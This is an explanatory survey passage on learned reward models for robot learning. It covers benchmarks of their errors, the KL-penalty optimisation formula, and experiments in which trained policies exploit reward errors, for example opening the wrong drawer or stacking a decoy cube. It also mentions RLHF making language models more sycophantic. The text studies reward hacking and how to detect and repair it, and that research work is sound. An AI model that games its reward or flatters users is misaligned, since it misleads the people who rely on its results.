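Training the reward network does little to stop it from misjudging rare or new behaviour. One recording in a thousand hardly affects the average loss, and behaviour that appears in no recording doesn't affect it at all. The network's score for such behaviour depends on which training recordings it resembles. Testing the network on held-out recordings doesn't help either if they come from the same early attempts as the training recordings.

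### Delusions and endless rallies

Cabi and colleagues call the reward network's mistakes "delusions" and corrected them with new reward sketches. Their policies often exploited these delusions in the early rounds on a new task, when the sketches covered only a small part of what the arm could do.

A new sketch corrects the reward network through the loss for success. Suppose the task is to stack a green block and a red one, and the network gives 0.9 to an arm that presses the green block against the side of the red one. This error adds nothing to the loss until someone sketches such an episode. If a person then draws the moment at 0.4, the network's output should be at most 0.7, so the frame adds 10 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 2 to the loss, and training lowers the score. The next policy may lead to a different delusion, which helps to explain why the team usually needed two or three rounds. The policies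 trained on stored recordings, so the team could see a delusion in the robot's behaviour only when they ran the new policy on the arm.

The Pong policy that avoided losing points without scoring any failed for a different reason. From the early comparisons, the reward network could learn that missing the ball is bad but little about winning a point, so it gave endless rallies a good reward. Christiano and colleagues explain that the network had captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to bizarre behaviour. Wrong answers cannot have caused the problem, because the comparisons in this test came from a program that used the game's real score.

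### Learning from failures

Cabi and colleagues added failures to the training data after a policy had exploited the network. Developers of shared reward models try to include failures from the start. Without artificial failures in its training data, RoboReward had an average error of 1.45 grades instead of 0.85, probably because the many demonstrations with a top grade led the model to give high grades too readily.

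Robometer's ranking scores show a similar benefit. Assuming no attempts tied, the version without artificial comparisons or recorded failures put about 35% of pairs in the wrong order. Adding the comparisons reduced this to 23%. Adding recorded failures as well removed about a fifth of the remaining errors, bringing the figure down to 18%.

Tian and colleagues tested whether reward models agree with people about real attempts, using RoboArena's recordings and evaluators' scores. They chose three models:

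- ReWiND learned from demonstrations and from altered versions of them that served as failures.
- GVL is a way of prompting a general model, in this case GPT-5, to estimate progress frame by frame.
- Robo-Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress.

The models put 72% to 77% of pairs in the same order as people did for picking up and placing objects. Agreement was in the low or middle 60s for pouring and for turning objects, and between 52% and 62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%. In one recording, a robot pouring nuts from a cup onto a plate spills some beside the plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND keep rising during the spill.

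Tian and colleagues conclude that the models give too much reward to unsafe or careless behaviour that people reject. The percentages count disagreements in both directions, so the evidence for this comes mainly from individual recordings, such as the spilled nuts and the lid that hit a bowl. The team also scored each attempt by adding up the model's rewards over all frames, which can favour an attempt that comes close early and then fails over one that succeeds slowly.

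One objection is that the models misjudge attempts because they lack information, such as the force of a contact, not because they lack examples of failure. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these attempts well without measuring forces. However, RoboArena's evaluators run the robots in their own laboratories, so they may notice details that the cameras miss.

The team added examples of failures to GVL's prompt to test whether they would help. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding pictures of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where the robot might miss the object or grab the wrong one. For pouring and tool use, GVL also needed examples of how the reward should fall during a bad attempt, and these raised accuracy by about 10%.

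Nobody had drawn such rewards by hand. GVL scored each pair of attempts ten times, and the team kept a set whose totals agreed with the evaluator's preference, much as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-5.5. The failures came from the tasks the team used for testing, so the experiment gives little evidence about tasks with no recorded failures.

### Four ways to earn credit wrongly

In most successful attempts, the robot moves as expected, time passes, and an object ends up somewhere new. A reward model could learn to score these signs without checking whether the task was done. Liang, Lin and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K to separate these signs from actual progress on the task. It contains 1,117 videos of trained policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot. Annotators marked when the robot completed or undid part of the task in each video, and a program used these marks to calculate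 the correct score at every moment.

The benchmark has four *contrast suites*, groups of videos in which one of the usual signs is misleading:

| Suite | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Action and effect | The robot wipes the table, but the stain remains. | The score is lower than for an attempt that removes the stain. |
| Constraints and order | The robot puts an item neatly into the wrong basket. | The score is lower than for the right basket. |
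| Persistence and reversal | The robot puts a book on a shelf, then knocks the shelf over. | The score falls when the shelf does. |
| Visibility | The camera doesn't show where the robot put the object. | The model reports that it cannot tell, or becomes less certain. |

Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models or versions of them, seven general models, and one model that chooses between fixed answers. Four of them show how much the results depend on what the score is used for. GPT-6.1 Sol is a general model that received the whole video at once in these tests, and VLAC-8B is a specialised model from 2025.

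| Model | Completed attempts in its top tenth | Failures with false credit | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer 4B | 100% | 9% | 26% | 18% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 90% | 3% | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87% | 6% | 24% | 74% |
| VLAC-8B | 40% | 72% | 29% | 12% |

The first column of figures shows how well each model picks out good recordings. It gives the percentage of attempts that completed the task among the top tenth of all attempts, ranked by the model's final score. A random choice would give 47%. A failed attempt received false credit if its final score was at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task. The false-credit column covers only 34 failures, all from the first two suites. Flora-Rewarder gave false credit to one of them and Robometer to three.

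The last two columns concern changes during an attempt, measured once a second. No model detected setbacks reliably. RoboReward 4B is an extreme case. Of the attempts it ranked in the top tenth, 93% were complete, but it detected only 4% of setbacks because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes. It could be useful for choosing recordings, but it would seldom lower a robot's reward for dropping something halfway through.

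The detection rate is low partly because of how the benchmark defines a setback. Its scoring rule gives some credit while the robot attempts a step and withdraws it if the attempt fails. About half of the 1,702 setbacks are failed attempts of this kind. A model that gave no credit for the attempt would be counted as missing the setback.

The models had particular difficulty detecting when the robot put an object in the wrong place. After the robot dropped something or failed to release it properly, each general model reported a setback 10 to 36 percentage points more often than usual. After a wrong placement, the increase was at most 4 points. Robometer did better, with an increase of 19 points, but no specialised model detected more than half of these mistakes. In one video, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's score rises to full progress. Wrong and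 right placements involve much the same movements, so a model has to check the destination against the instruction.

Setbacks in which the robot undid finished work were easier to detect. Robometer detected 55% of them and a version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 detected 68%, although all 66 examples came from seven attempts. In one example, a robot knocked over the shelf it had been putting books on. Five of the nine models shown lowered their scores almost to zero, but two others finished with higher scores than before the shelf fell.

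Hiding the decisive view lowered accuracy for 24 of the 26 models that could work from a single camera. In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing useful about the task. Six of the seven general models still reported progress in 55% to 99% of cases when they compared two successive frames from these videos. The prompt made them choose between progress and a setback, so they could not decline to answer.

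A common test of progress models would miss many of these errors. It measures how closely the score follows elapsed time in successful demonstrations. A model that ignored the video and tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect result, and RoboReward gets a correlation of 0.81. Liang, Lin and colleagues also looked at 131 attempts that included a setback or ended with the task unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task on most of these attempts.

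### Rewording the instruction

A shared reward model also receives an instruction, and its score should not depend on how the instruction is worded. "Put the cup on the plate" and "the cup should end up on the plate" describe the same result. To test this, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 rewordings of their instructions, about nine for each recording. They checked that each rewording kept the original meaning.

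Rewording the text given to a model could change its judgement of the same recording from failure to success. Scores varied more when the new wording was further from the original. Larger models and models that reasoned in writing before answering were not reliably more stable, but models trained specifically to score robot recordings were much more stable than general ones.

A model that gave every recording a 3 would be stable without being accurate. But scores that change with the wording are a problem for training, because engineers usually choose one wording and keep it. If that wording leads the model to accept an unfinished task, the policy will receive the same wrong reward throughout training.

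### Checking the highest scores

The most direct fix is to have people judge the policy's current behavior. Since they can check only a few attempts, the program must choose which to show them. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), the program chose the pictures that the reward network scored highest.

In reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), a network estimates the probability that a camera picture shows the finished task, and the logarithm of that probability is the reward. At fixed intervals, the program shows a person the highest-scoring picture since the last query, and the person labels it as a success or a failure. The program adds this label to the training data and trains the network on it before the robot continues practicing.

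Asking about high-scoring pictures suits the problem because the policy is trained to get high scores. The robot learns to fail if the network wrongly gives a failure a high score, and only high-scoring pictures can contain this error. Wrongly giving a success a low score may only slow the robot's learning. Singh and colleagues also tried asking about the pictures on which the network was least certain, but this did not work well. The network can be confident when it wrongly gives a high score, so choosing pictures by uncertainty may miss such errors.

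### Using the policy's attempts as failures

People can also supply examples of success and leave the program to find the failures. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, introduced a method of this kind, known as VICE:

1. A user provides examples of the finished task, such as pictures of a book in a shelf. The user doesn't have to show how the book got there.
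2. The policy makes new attempts.
3. A network learns to distinguish the user's examples from the policy's attempts, all of which it treats as failures.
4. The policy trains on a reward from this network, and the process returns to step 2.

Some of the attempts in step 3 may be successes, so it seems strange to treat them all as failures. A simplified version shows why this can still work. If the network sees equal numbers of examples and attempts, its best estimate that a situation $s$ came from the examples is:

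$$D(s) = \frac{p_{\text{examples}}(s)}{p_{\text{examples}}(s) + p_{\text{policy}}(s)}$$

Here $p_{\text{examples}}(s)$ is how often the situation occurs in the user's examples, and $p_{\text{policy}}(s)$ is how often it occurs in the policy's attempts. Suppose the network first gives 0.9 to a book leaning against the outside of the shelf. No example shows this, so once the policy starts doing it, the best estimate is 0. A book standing properly in the shelf appears in both sets. If it is equally common in both, the estimate is 0.5, still well above the false success. (VICE's full formula also includes the probability of the policy's action.)

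The same rule can penalise a real success that looks different from the examples, such as a book placed in another free slot. Singh and colleagues therefore combined VICE with their questions to a person. If the person says that a high-scoring picture shows a success, the picture is added to the examples. Otherwise nothing needs to change, because VICE already counts it as a failure. The researchers also adapted VICE to learn from stored attempts, because the original needed millions of steps of practice.

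Singh and colleagues tested the methods on a real arm that worked only from camera images. The user supplied 80 pictures of success for each task, and training took between one and a half and four hours. These are the success rates in ten test attempts:

| Task | Questions to the user | Network without either repair | VICE only | Questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
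| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in a shelf | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The questions covered less than half a percent of the steps in each run. The combination worked on all three tasks, while the unrepaired network failed on all of them. The differences between VICE and the questions on the mug and the book could partly reflect luck, because each method ran five times in simulation and both succeeded in some runs and failed in others. All three tasks have a final state that a single picture can show. These methods would need changes to reward a gentle grasp, which depends on how the robot moved.

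### Adapting the instruction before training

Retraining a large vision-language model during practice is expensive, and engineers who have no access to its weights can't do it at all. They can still change the instruction they give the model. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Demo2Reward, which uses the sensitivity to wording that Jeung and colleagues found.

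The method needs three to ten demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. A program cuts each demonstration short at every possible point, which produces many unfinished attempts and a few finished ones. The reward model judges them using the current instruction. A second model looks at examples of its mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it leads to a higher value of:

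$$\text{correctly rejected failures} + 0.01 \times \text{correctly accepted successes}$$

Both terms are proportions between 0 and 1. The weight of 0.01 makes avoiding false successes a hundred times as important as recognising real ones. In a simulated task where a robot moves a can, the model with the original instruction accepted every success but also 26.1% of the unfinished attempts, for a value of 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. After the search, the model accepted none of the unfinished attempts and 68.8% of the successes, for a value of 1.007.

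An instruction that made the model reject everything would score 1.000, which is almost as good, but it would be useless as a reward. Once the search finds such an instruction, it rarely recovers. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeat the search ten times and keep the best result.

The resulting instructions are more specific than the originals. They describe what the objects look like, state where each must end up, and list details to ignore. Some are wrong about the scene. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because this matches how the model interprets the picture.

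Missing almost a third of the real successes slows learning, but it does less harm than rewarding failures. In a simulated task with a nut, a policy trained with the original instruction collected more and more reward without completing the task. The new instructions improved success rates on the simulated tasks by up to 40%. RoboReward's grades led to almost no success on the four tasks where the researchers compared the two methods. When a real robot arm had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 practice attempts was 20% higher with the new instruction than with the old one, and close to the rate with a hand-defined success test.

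The false-success rate of zero was measured on the same demonstrations that guided the search. Their failures are all unfinished parts of successful attempts, so none shows a wrong basket or a shelf falling over. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that the instruction may stop working if the lighting or camera view changes. The instruction stays fixed during practice, so if the policy finds a new false success, the robot keeps earning reward for it until someone notices. Singh and colleagues' questions could reveal the same mistake during training, because a false success would be among the highest-scoring pictures.

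## How optimising the policy magnifies reward errors

Training makes high-scoring attempts more common even when their scores are wrong, and stronger training makes them more common still. Researchers often limit this with a *KL penalty*, which reduces the reward as the policy moves further from its starting behaviour. With this penalty, a short formula describes the ideal result of training and can help predict which reward errors training will magnify.

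### What training does to each attempt

Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the starting policy produces an attempt $\tau$, and $\pi(\tau)$ the probability that the trained policy does. The *KL divergence* measures how far apart the two policies are:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

The divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy is 0 if they behave identically. Suppose the starting policy grasps a mug by its handle in a tenth of its attempts, and the trained policy produces only those handle grasps, in the same relative proportions. Each of them is now ten times as likely, so the divergence is $\ln 10$, about 2.3.

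Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

A large $\beta$ makes change expensive, so optimisation is weak. A small $\beta$ allows strong optimisation. The policy that maximises this expression is:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

In other words, training multiplies each attempt's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. To see why this policy is the best one, take the logarithm of the formula, solve it for $r(\tau)$ and put the result into the expression above. The expression becomes:

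$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is 0 if $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$ and negative otherwise, so no other policy can do better. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives this argument for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version for whole episodes.

The exponential can turn a very rare mistake into the robot's usual behaviour. Suppose the arm squeezes a ball against the side of a basket in one attempt out of 1,000, and the reward network wrongly gives the squeeze a 1. Every other attempt gets a 0, because the arm cannot lift the ball yet. The network's average error on these attempts is only 0.001, but training raises the squeeze from 0.1% of attempts to 0.7% if $1/\beta$ is 2, to 13% if it is 5, and to 96% if it is 10.

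A network can predict rewards with little error and still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning that the trained policy falls far short of the best possible one under the true reward. This is how *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result of *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025).

### Which outcomes become more common

The formula also applies to groups of attempts, such as all those that end in success. When optimisation is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the new share of an outcome $c$ is approximately:

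$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p_0(c)$ is the outcome's share before training, $\bar r_c$ is its mean reward, and $\bar r$ is the mean reward of all attempts. An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean, so a failure can become more common even if successes score higher.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same condition to explain why training on human feedback can make language models more likely to agree with a user's false belief. If agreeing with the user gets a higher mean reward than correcting them, even weak optimisation makes agreement more common.

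Luo and colleagues applied the condition to a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Sometimes it opened the upper drawer instead, which is a wrong-object failure. The reward was Robometer's estimate of the chance that the task had succeeded.

The table applies the formula to their figures for the starting policy. It is only an illustration, because it treats the reward as constant within each outcome and sets $1/\beta$ to 2. The mean for other failures follows from the overall mean of 0.32.

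| Outcome | Share before | Mean reward | $e^{2r}$ | Share × $e^{2r}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.61 | 29% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.47 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.99 | 48% |

The last column is each product divided by their total, 2.07. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow, while the share of low-scoring failures, in which the robot achieved little, shrinks. If wrong-object failures had scored 0.18 like the other failures, they would have fallen to 11% and successes would have risen to 34%, so the reward's mistake also lowers the robot's success rate.

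### Training on the wrong drawer

To test this, Luo and colleagues trained the policy with Robometer's weights frozen. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 practice attempts, or 5,040 in all. They then tested the policy from 512 fixed random starts and used the simulator's own measurements to classify each attempt. A success meant opening the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. A wrong-object failure meant pulling the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 millimetres further out without completing the task.

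As a control, they repeated the training with a ground-truth reward, the distance the middle drawer had opened. They also tried RoboReward 8B and the method that Robometer's developers recommend for practical use, which adds up progress rewards and ends the episode when the model detects success. The table shows the changes in percentage points. Before training, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% were wrong-object failures.

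| Reward | Training runs | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's final success estimate | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's recommended method | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With the ground-truth reward, wrong-object failures rose slightly, but within the margin of error. With Robometer's success estimate, they rose in all five runs and in three more added later. Since the task, starting policy and training algorithm were the same, the difference must come from the reward.

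Even the rise in successes overstates the improvement, because in about half of the additional successes under Robometer, the robot also pulled the upper drawer further out. Over all eight runs, successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 under the ground-truth reward.

The same pattern appeared with a second starting policy on a different drawer layout, where Robometer raised successes by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Comparing attempts from the same random starts before and after training, across five runs, shows that 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. So the robot mostly learned to open a drawer, whether or not it was the right one, where it had previously achieved little.

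Robometer evidently has the same weakness with wrong-object failures that its developers had found in RoboReward, at least when the wrong object is another drawer. In a related drawer experiment, its success detector would have ended 89% of wrong-object failures and counted them as successes, but would have done the same for only 73% of real successes.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies, without further training, on a real Franka arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each row of the next table covers 120 trials.

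| Policy | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Wrong-object failures were 14.2 percentage points more common with Robometer than with the ground-truth reward (95% interval about 4 to 25 points). The rise in successes under Robometer could be due to chance.

### Why the usual checks passed

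Engineers usually check that a reward model gives higher scores to successes than to failures, and that the robot succeeds more often after training. Robometer passed both checks.

A standard measure for the first check is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. For the starting policy this was 85%, where guessing would give 50%. But the figure combines two very different results. Successes outscored other failures 91% of the time and wrong-object failures only 54% of the time. Because just 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-object failures, they had little effect on the total:

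$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

The combined figure can be high even when the model scores attempts on the wrong drawer above successes. Among all the attempts that Luo and colleagues collected with the second starting policy and policies trained from it, successes outscored wrong-object failures only 37% of the time, but the combined figure was 81%.

The second check passed because training turned some low-scoring failures into successes while turning others into wrong-object failures. An engineer who counted only successes would have seen steady improvement.

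The researchers traced the high scores to how Robometer handles the instruction. They rescored recorded attempts with Robometer after changing the instruction to "open the top drawer". Attempts that opened the middle drawer, now the wrong one, averaged 0.75, while attempts that opened the top drawer without completing the original task averaged 0.60. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored close to 0.01. Robometer's scores therefore distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another. RoboReward had the same problem, with average grades of 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one.

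Robometer's training data could easily fail to teach a model to check which of two similar objects the robot moved. The data includes videos of robots doing a different task from the one in the instruction, but a model can learn to reject many of those without checking the object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

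### A prediction made before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts and their rewards, so engineers can use it before training. Luo and colleagues tried this on a second simulated task, in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, was either blue or a similar red. The starting policy tended to choose a cube by its position, largely regardless of which cube was there. Before training, the researchers predicted whether Robometer would make the robot stack the decoy more often in each of three arrangements.

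| Arrangement | Mean reward, correct stacks | Mean reward, decoy stacks | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in position 1, similar red decoy in position 2 | 0.55 | 0.67 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target in position 2, similar red decoy in position 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target in position 1, red or blue decoy in position 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

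All three predictions were correct. With a ground-truth reward, decoy stacks disappeared in the first arrangement too. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from position 2, whichever cube it was, which led the robot to the decoy in the first arrangement and the target in the second.

The right comparison for each prediction depended on which outcomes could replace each other. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other outcome, so Luo and colleagues compared its score with the overall mean. In the second arrangement, the policy had to choose between two positions, and using position 2 more often meant using position 1 less, so they compared decoy stacks with correct stacks. Comparing the decoy stacks' score of 0.52 with the overall mean of 0.34 would have led them to predict an increase in decoy stacks.

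The result in the third arrangement also depended on the policy's habit of using much the same position whichever decoy was present. Similar red decoys still scored higher than the target, but blue decoys scored much lower. Averaged over both colours, position 1 was better, so the robot learned to use it and stopped stacking either decoy. Practising with a more obvious decoy prevented a mistake with a less obvious one, at least for a policy with this habit.

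### Checking the starting policy's failures

Luo and colleagues turned the prediction into a check that engineers can run on a new reward:

1. Run the starting policy and record its attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

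The check gave the right answer in all nine comparisons, although two of the predictions were made after training. It took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A program can label the attempts in simulation, and a person can reasonably watch and label 120 short videos of a real robot. When Robometer scored the videos of the real arm's 120 attempts before training, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 and all attempts averaged 0.10, so the check would have rejected Robometer for this task.

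An engineer still has to think of the failure in advance, because sorting attempts only into successes and failures will not reveal it. The failure also has to occur in the sample. If the starting policy squeezes the ball in one attempt out of 1,000, a sample of 512 attempts has a 60% chance of containing no example. Training can also produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed, and reweighting that policy's attempts cannot predict it.

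This last problem may explain some of the difference between the formula and the results. Luo and colleagues repeated the drawer calculation using the score of every attempt, and chose $\beta$ to match the rise in reward during training. For Robometer, the formula predicted that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. The average rises over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The training algorithm limited the size of each update instead of penalising the total distance from the starting policy, so even a perfect calculation might not have matched the results.

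### Stronger and gentler optimisation

With strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages, and the robot can end up succeeding less often than it did at the start. Luo and colleagues produced this result by freezing a drawer policy and training a small program to choose among 24 fixed sets of noise for it. The program could concentrate on whichever set scored best. Across two of these runs, with 64 test attempts each, successes fell from 22 to 8 and wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107. With a ground-truth reward, the same method produced 112 successes and one wrong-object failure.

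The researchers trained 20 such programs on the two tasks, using either Robometer or an older reward model called LIV. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of them. None of the six drawer runs with LIV showed an increase.

Research on language models had already shown that performance can rise and then fall as training continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges, so that they could measure the "true" score cheaply. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons and then optimised a language model against each of the smaller ones. The true score $R$ followed this curve:

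$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

The constant $a$ describes the gain from optimisation, and $b$ describes how quickly errors reduce it. The true score peaks when $\ln d = a/b - 1$ and falls afterwards, even if the smaller model's score is still rising. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the language model could move further from its starting point before the true score fell. More comparisons also helped.

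Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. The drawer failure differs because the starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts, so training did not have to find a new behaviour. Gao and colleagues' experiment also leaves out mistakes by human judges. As an example of such a mistake, they give the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

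A natural remedy is to optimise more gently, by stopping early or increasing the KL penalty. In the drawer task, this only slowed the growth of the failure. These are the average changes for the second starting policy, in percentage points:

| Training rounds | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Stopping after 20 rounds would have avoided almost half of the extra wrong-object failures, but also lost more than half of the extra successes. The formula for weak optimisation implies the same trade-off, because any outcome with an above-average reward becomes more likely from the start. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this result may depend on the training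 settings.

More comparisons can make stronger optimisation safe. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain for language models grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify about 2.3 more units of divergence. However, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the maximum gain by only about 40%. The result also assumes that the comparisons reflect what people want, apart from random errors, so it does not cover cases where the camera misleads the judges.

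*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if extremely large reward errors are common enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting policy. The reward models measured in the paper did not appear to have such errors. Robometer's success estimate cannot have them either, because it never exceeds 1, but the robot trained on it still learned to open the wrong drawer.

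### Removing the credit for the wrong object

If the check finds a problem, engineers have to change the reward. Luo and colleagues did this by changing the pictures that Robometer scored. After each simulated attempt, a program returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position and rendered the pictures again. If the robot had wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new pictures showed it closed, so the robot appeared to have achieved nothing.

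This lowered the average score of the starting policy's wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19 and left the average for successes almost unchanged at 0.61. The overall mean was 0.27, so the reward now passed the check. Training with it raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, much as training with the ground-truth reward had. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and successes rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, 10.8% of attempts with the repaired policies were wrong-object failures, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. The success rates were about the same.

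Rendering the pictures again without moving anything back did not solve the problem, so the benefit came from resetting the objects. The researchers also tried giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. This cut the policy's successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 original successes, so the rule removed the reward from nearly all of them.

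The repair needs a simulator that can restore each scene and move objects back. The policies on the real arm had learned in simulation, so the experiment does not show how to correct the reward for a robot that practises in a real kitchen. Resetting the unnamed objects also hides any damage to them. If the robot knocked over a glass while opening the right drawer, the glass would be standing in the new pictures. The method also cannot detect when the robot puts the right object in the wrong place.

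In another repair, Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 labelled drawer attempts from a simulator, 91 of them successful, and multiplied its estimate of success by Robometer's score. For the second starting policy, this raised the success rate by 15.5 points and left wrong-object failures about the same. The classifier worked just as well without Robometer. People could label a similar number of real videos, but the researchers tested only labels from the simulator. Each task also needs its own classifier.

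*Dream2Reward* (2026) learns from successful demonstrations how the scene should change next, and rewards the robot when the actual change is similar in direction and size. It needs no failure labels or simulator, and it reduced reward hacking in several experiments, including some on real robots. For the drawer task, the change it predicts would still have to depend on which drawer the instruction names.

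*CRITICHACK* covers only two tasks, and only the drawer task on a real robot. The upper drawer was also partly open at the start, which may have made it unusually easy to pull. It is therefore unknown how often wrong-object failures become more common in ordinary robot training, but counting them separately from other failures would show whether they do.
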